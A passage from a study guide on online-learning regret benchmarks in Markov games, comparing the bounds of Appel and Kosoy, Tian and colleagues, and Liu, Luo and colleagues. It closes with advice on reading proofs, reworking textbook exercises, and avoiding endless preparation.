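| Best guarantee if the opponent sees the learner's move first | Appel and Kosoy, for robust MDPs | 0 | 0 |
| Best guarantee if both move at once | Tian and colleagues | 50 | 50 |
| Best fixed choice in hindsight | Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapter 11 | 100 | 100 |

So when Appel and Kosoy compare their bound with the earlier one, the two bounds also use different benchmarks. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that Appel and Kosoy's guarantee uses the weaker benchmark and can't be applied directly when both players move at once. They prove √K regret over K episodes for that case, against a still stronger benchmark from their earlier paper, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026). This benchmark allows the opponent only the strategies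 it actually used, so its value in the coin game would also be 100. Their algorithm isn't efficient, and finding a polynomial-time one remains an open problem.

Tian and colleagues prove that a learner can't feasibly match the hindsight benchmark in these games, using an example that works like a combination lock. The learner earns a reward only if it makes all H binary choices correctly, and the opponent scrambles the intermediate states so that they reveal nothing. The problem is then as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, which is more than a trillion for H = 40.

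Anyone who reads several of these papers should write each one's benchmark on its first page, as a formula and as a number for the coin game, along with its definition of "learnable". For Appel and Kosoy, "learnable" requires regret of order T^p with p below 1, so regret of T/ln T doesn't qualify, even though it is sublinear.

The effects of skipping exercises show up late, usually when a reader agrees with every line of a proof but can't say which line uses which assumption. Having an AI model do the exercises is harder to detect, because the written solutions are correct. Changing a detail of an exercise can expose both problems. For example, exercise 19.3 can be changed to count the rounds in which the width is at least 2 instead of 1. A reader who did the original exercise will see at once that the determinant now grows at least fivefold in each such round, so fewer of these rounds are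 possible. Anyone who didn't do the work would do better to start again on paper, without the model.

The last failure, endless preparation, is easy to mistake for diligence. One sign of it is a set of notes organised by chapter that contains no theorem from any alignment paper. The reader can avoid this by reading section 1.1 of Appel and Kosoy before any preparation and listing every symbol and claim they don't understand. That list determines what to study next, and the reader returns to the section after each chapter to cross off what they now understand. If the list stops getting shorter, the reader is studying the wrong chapters.
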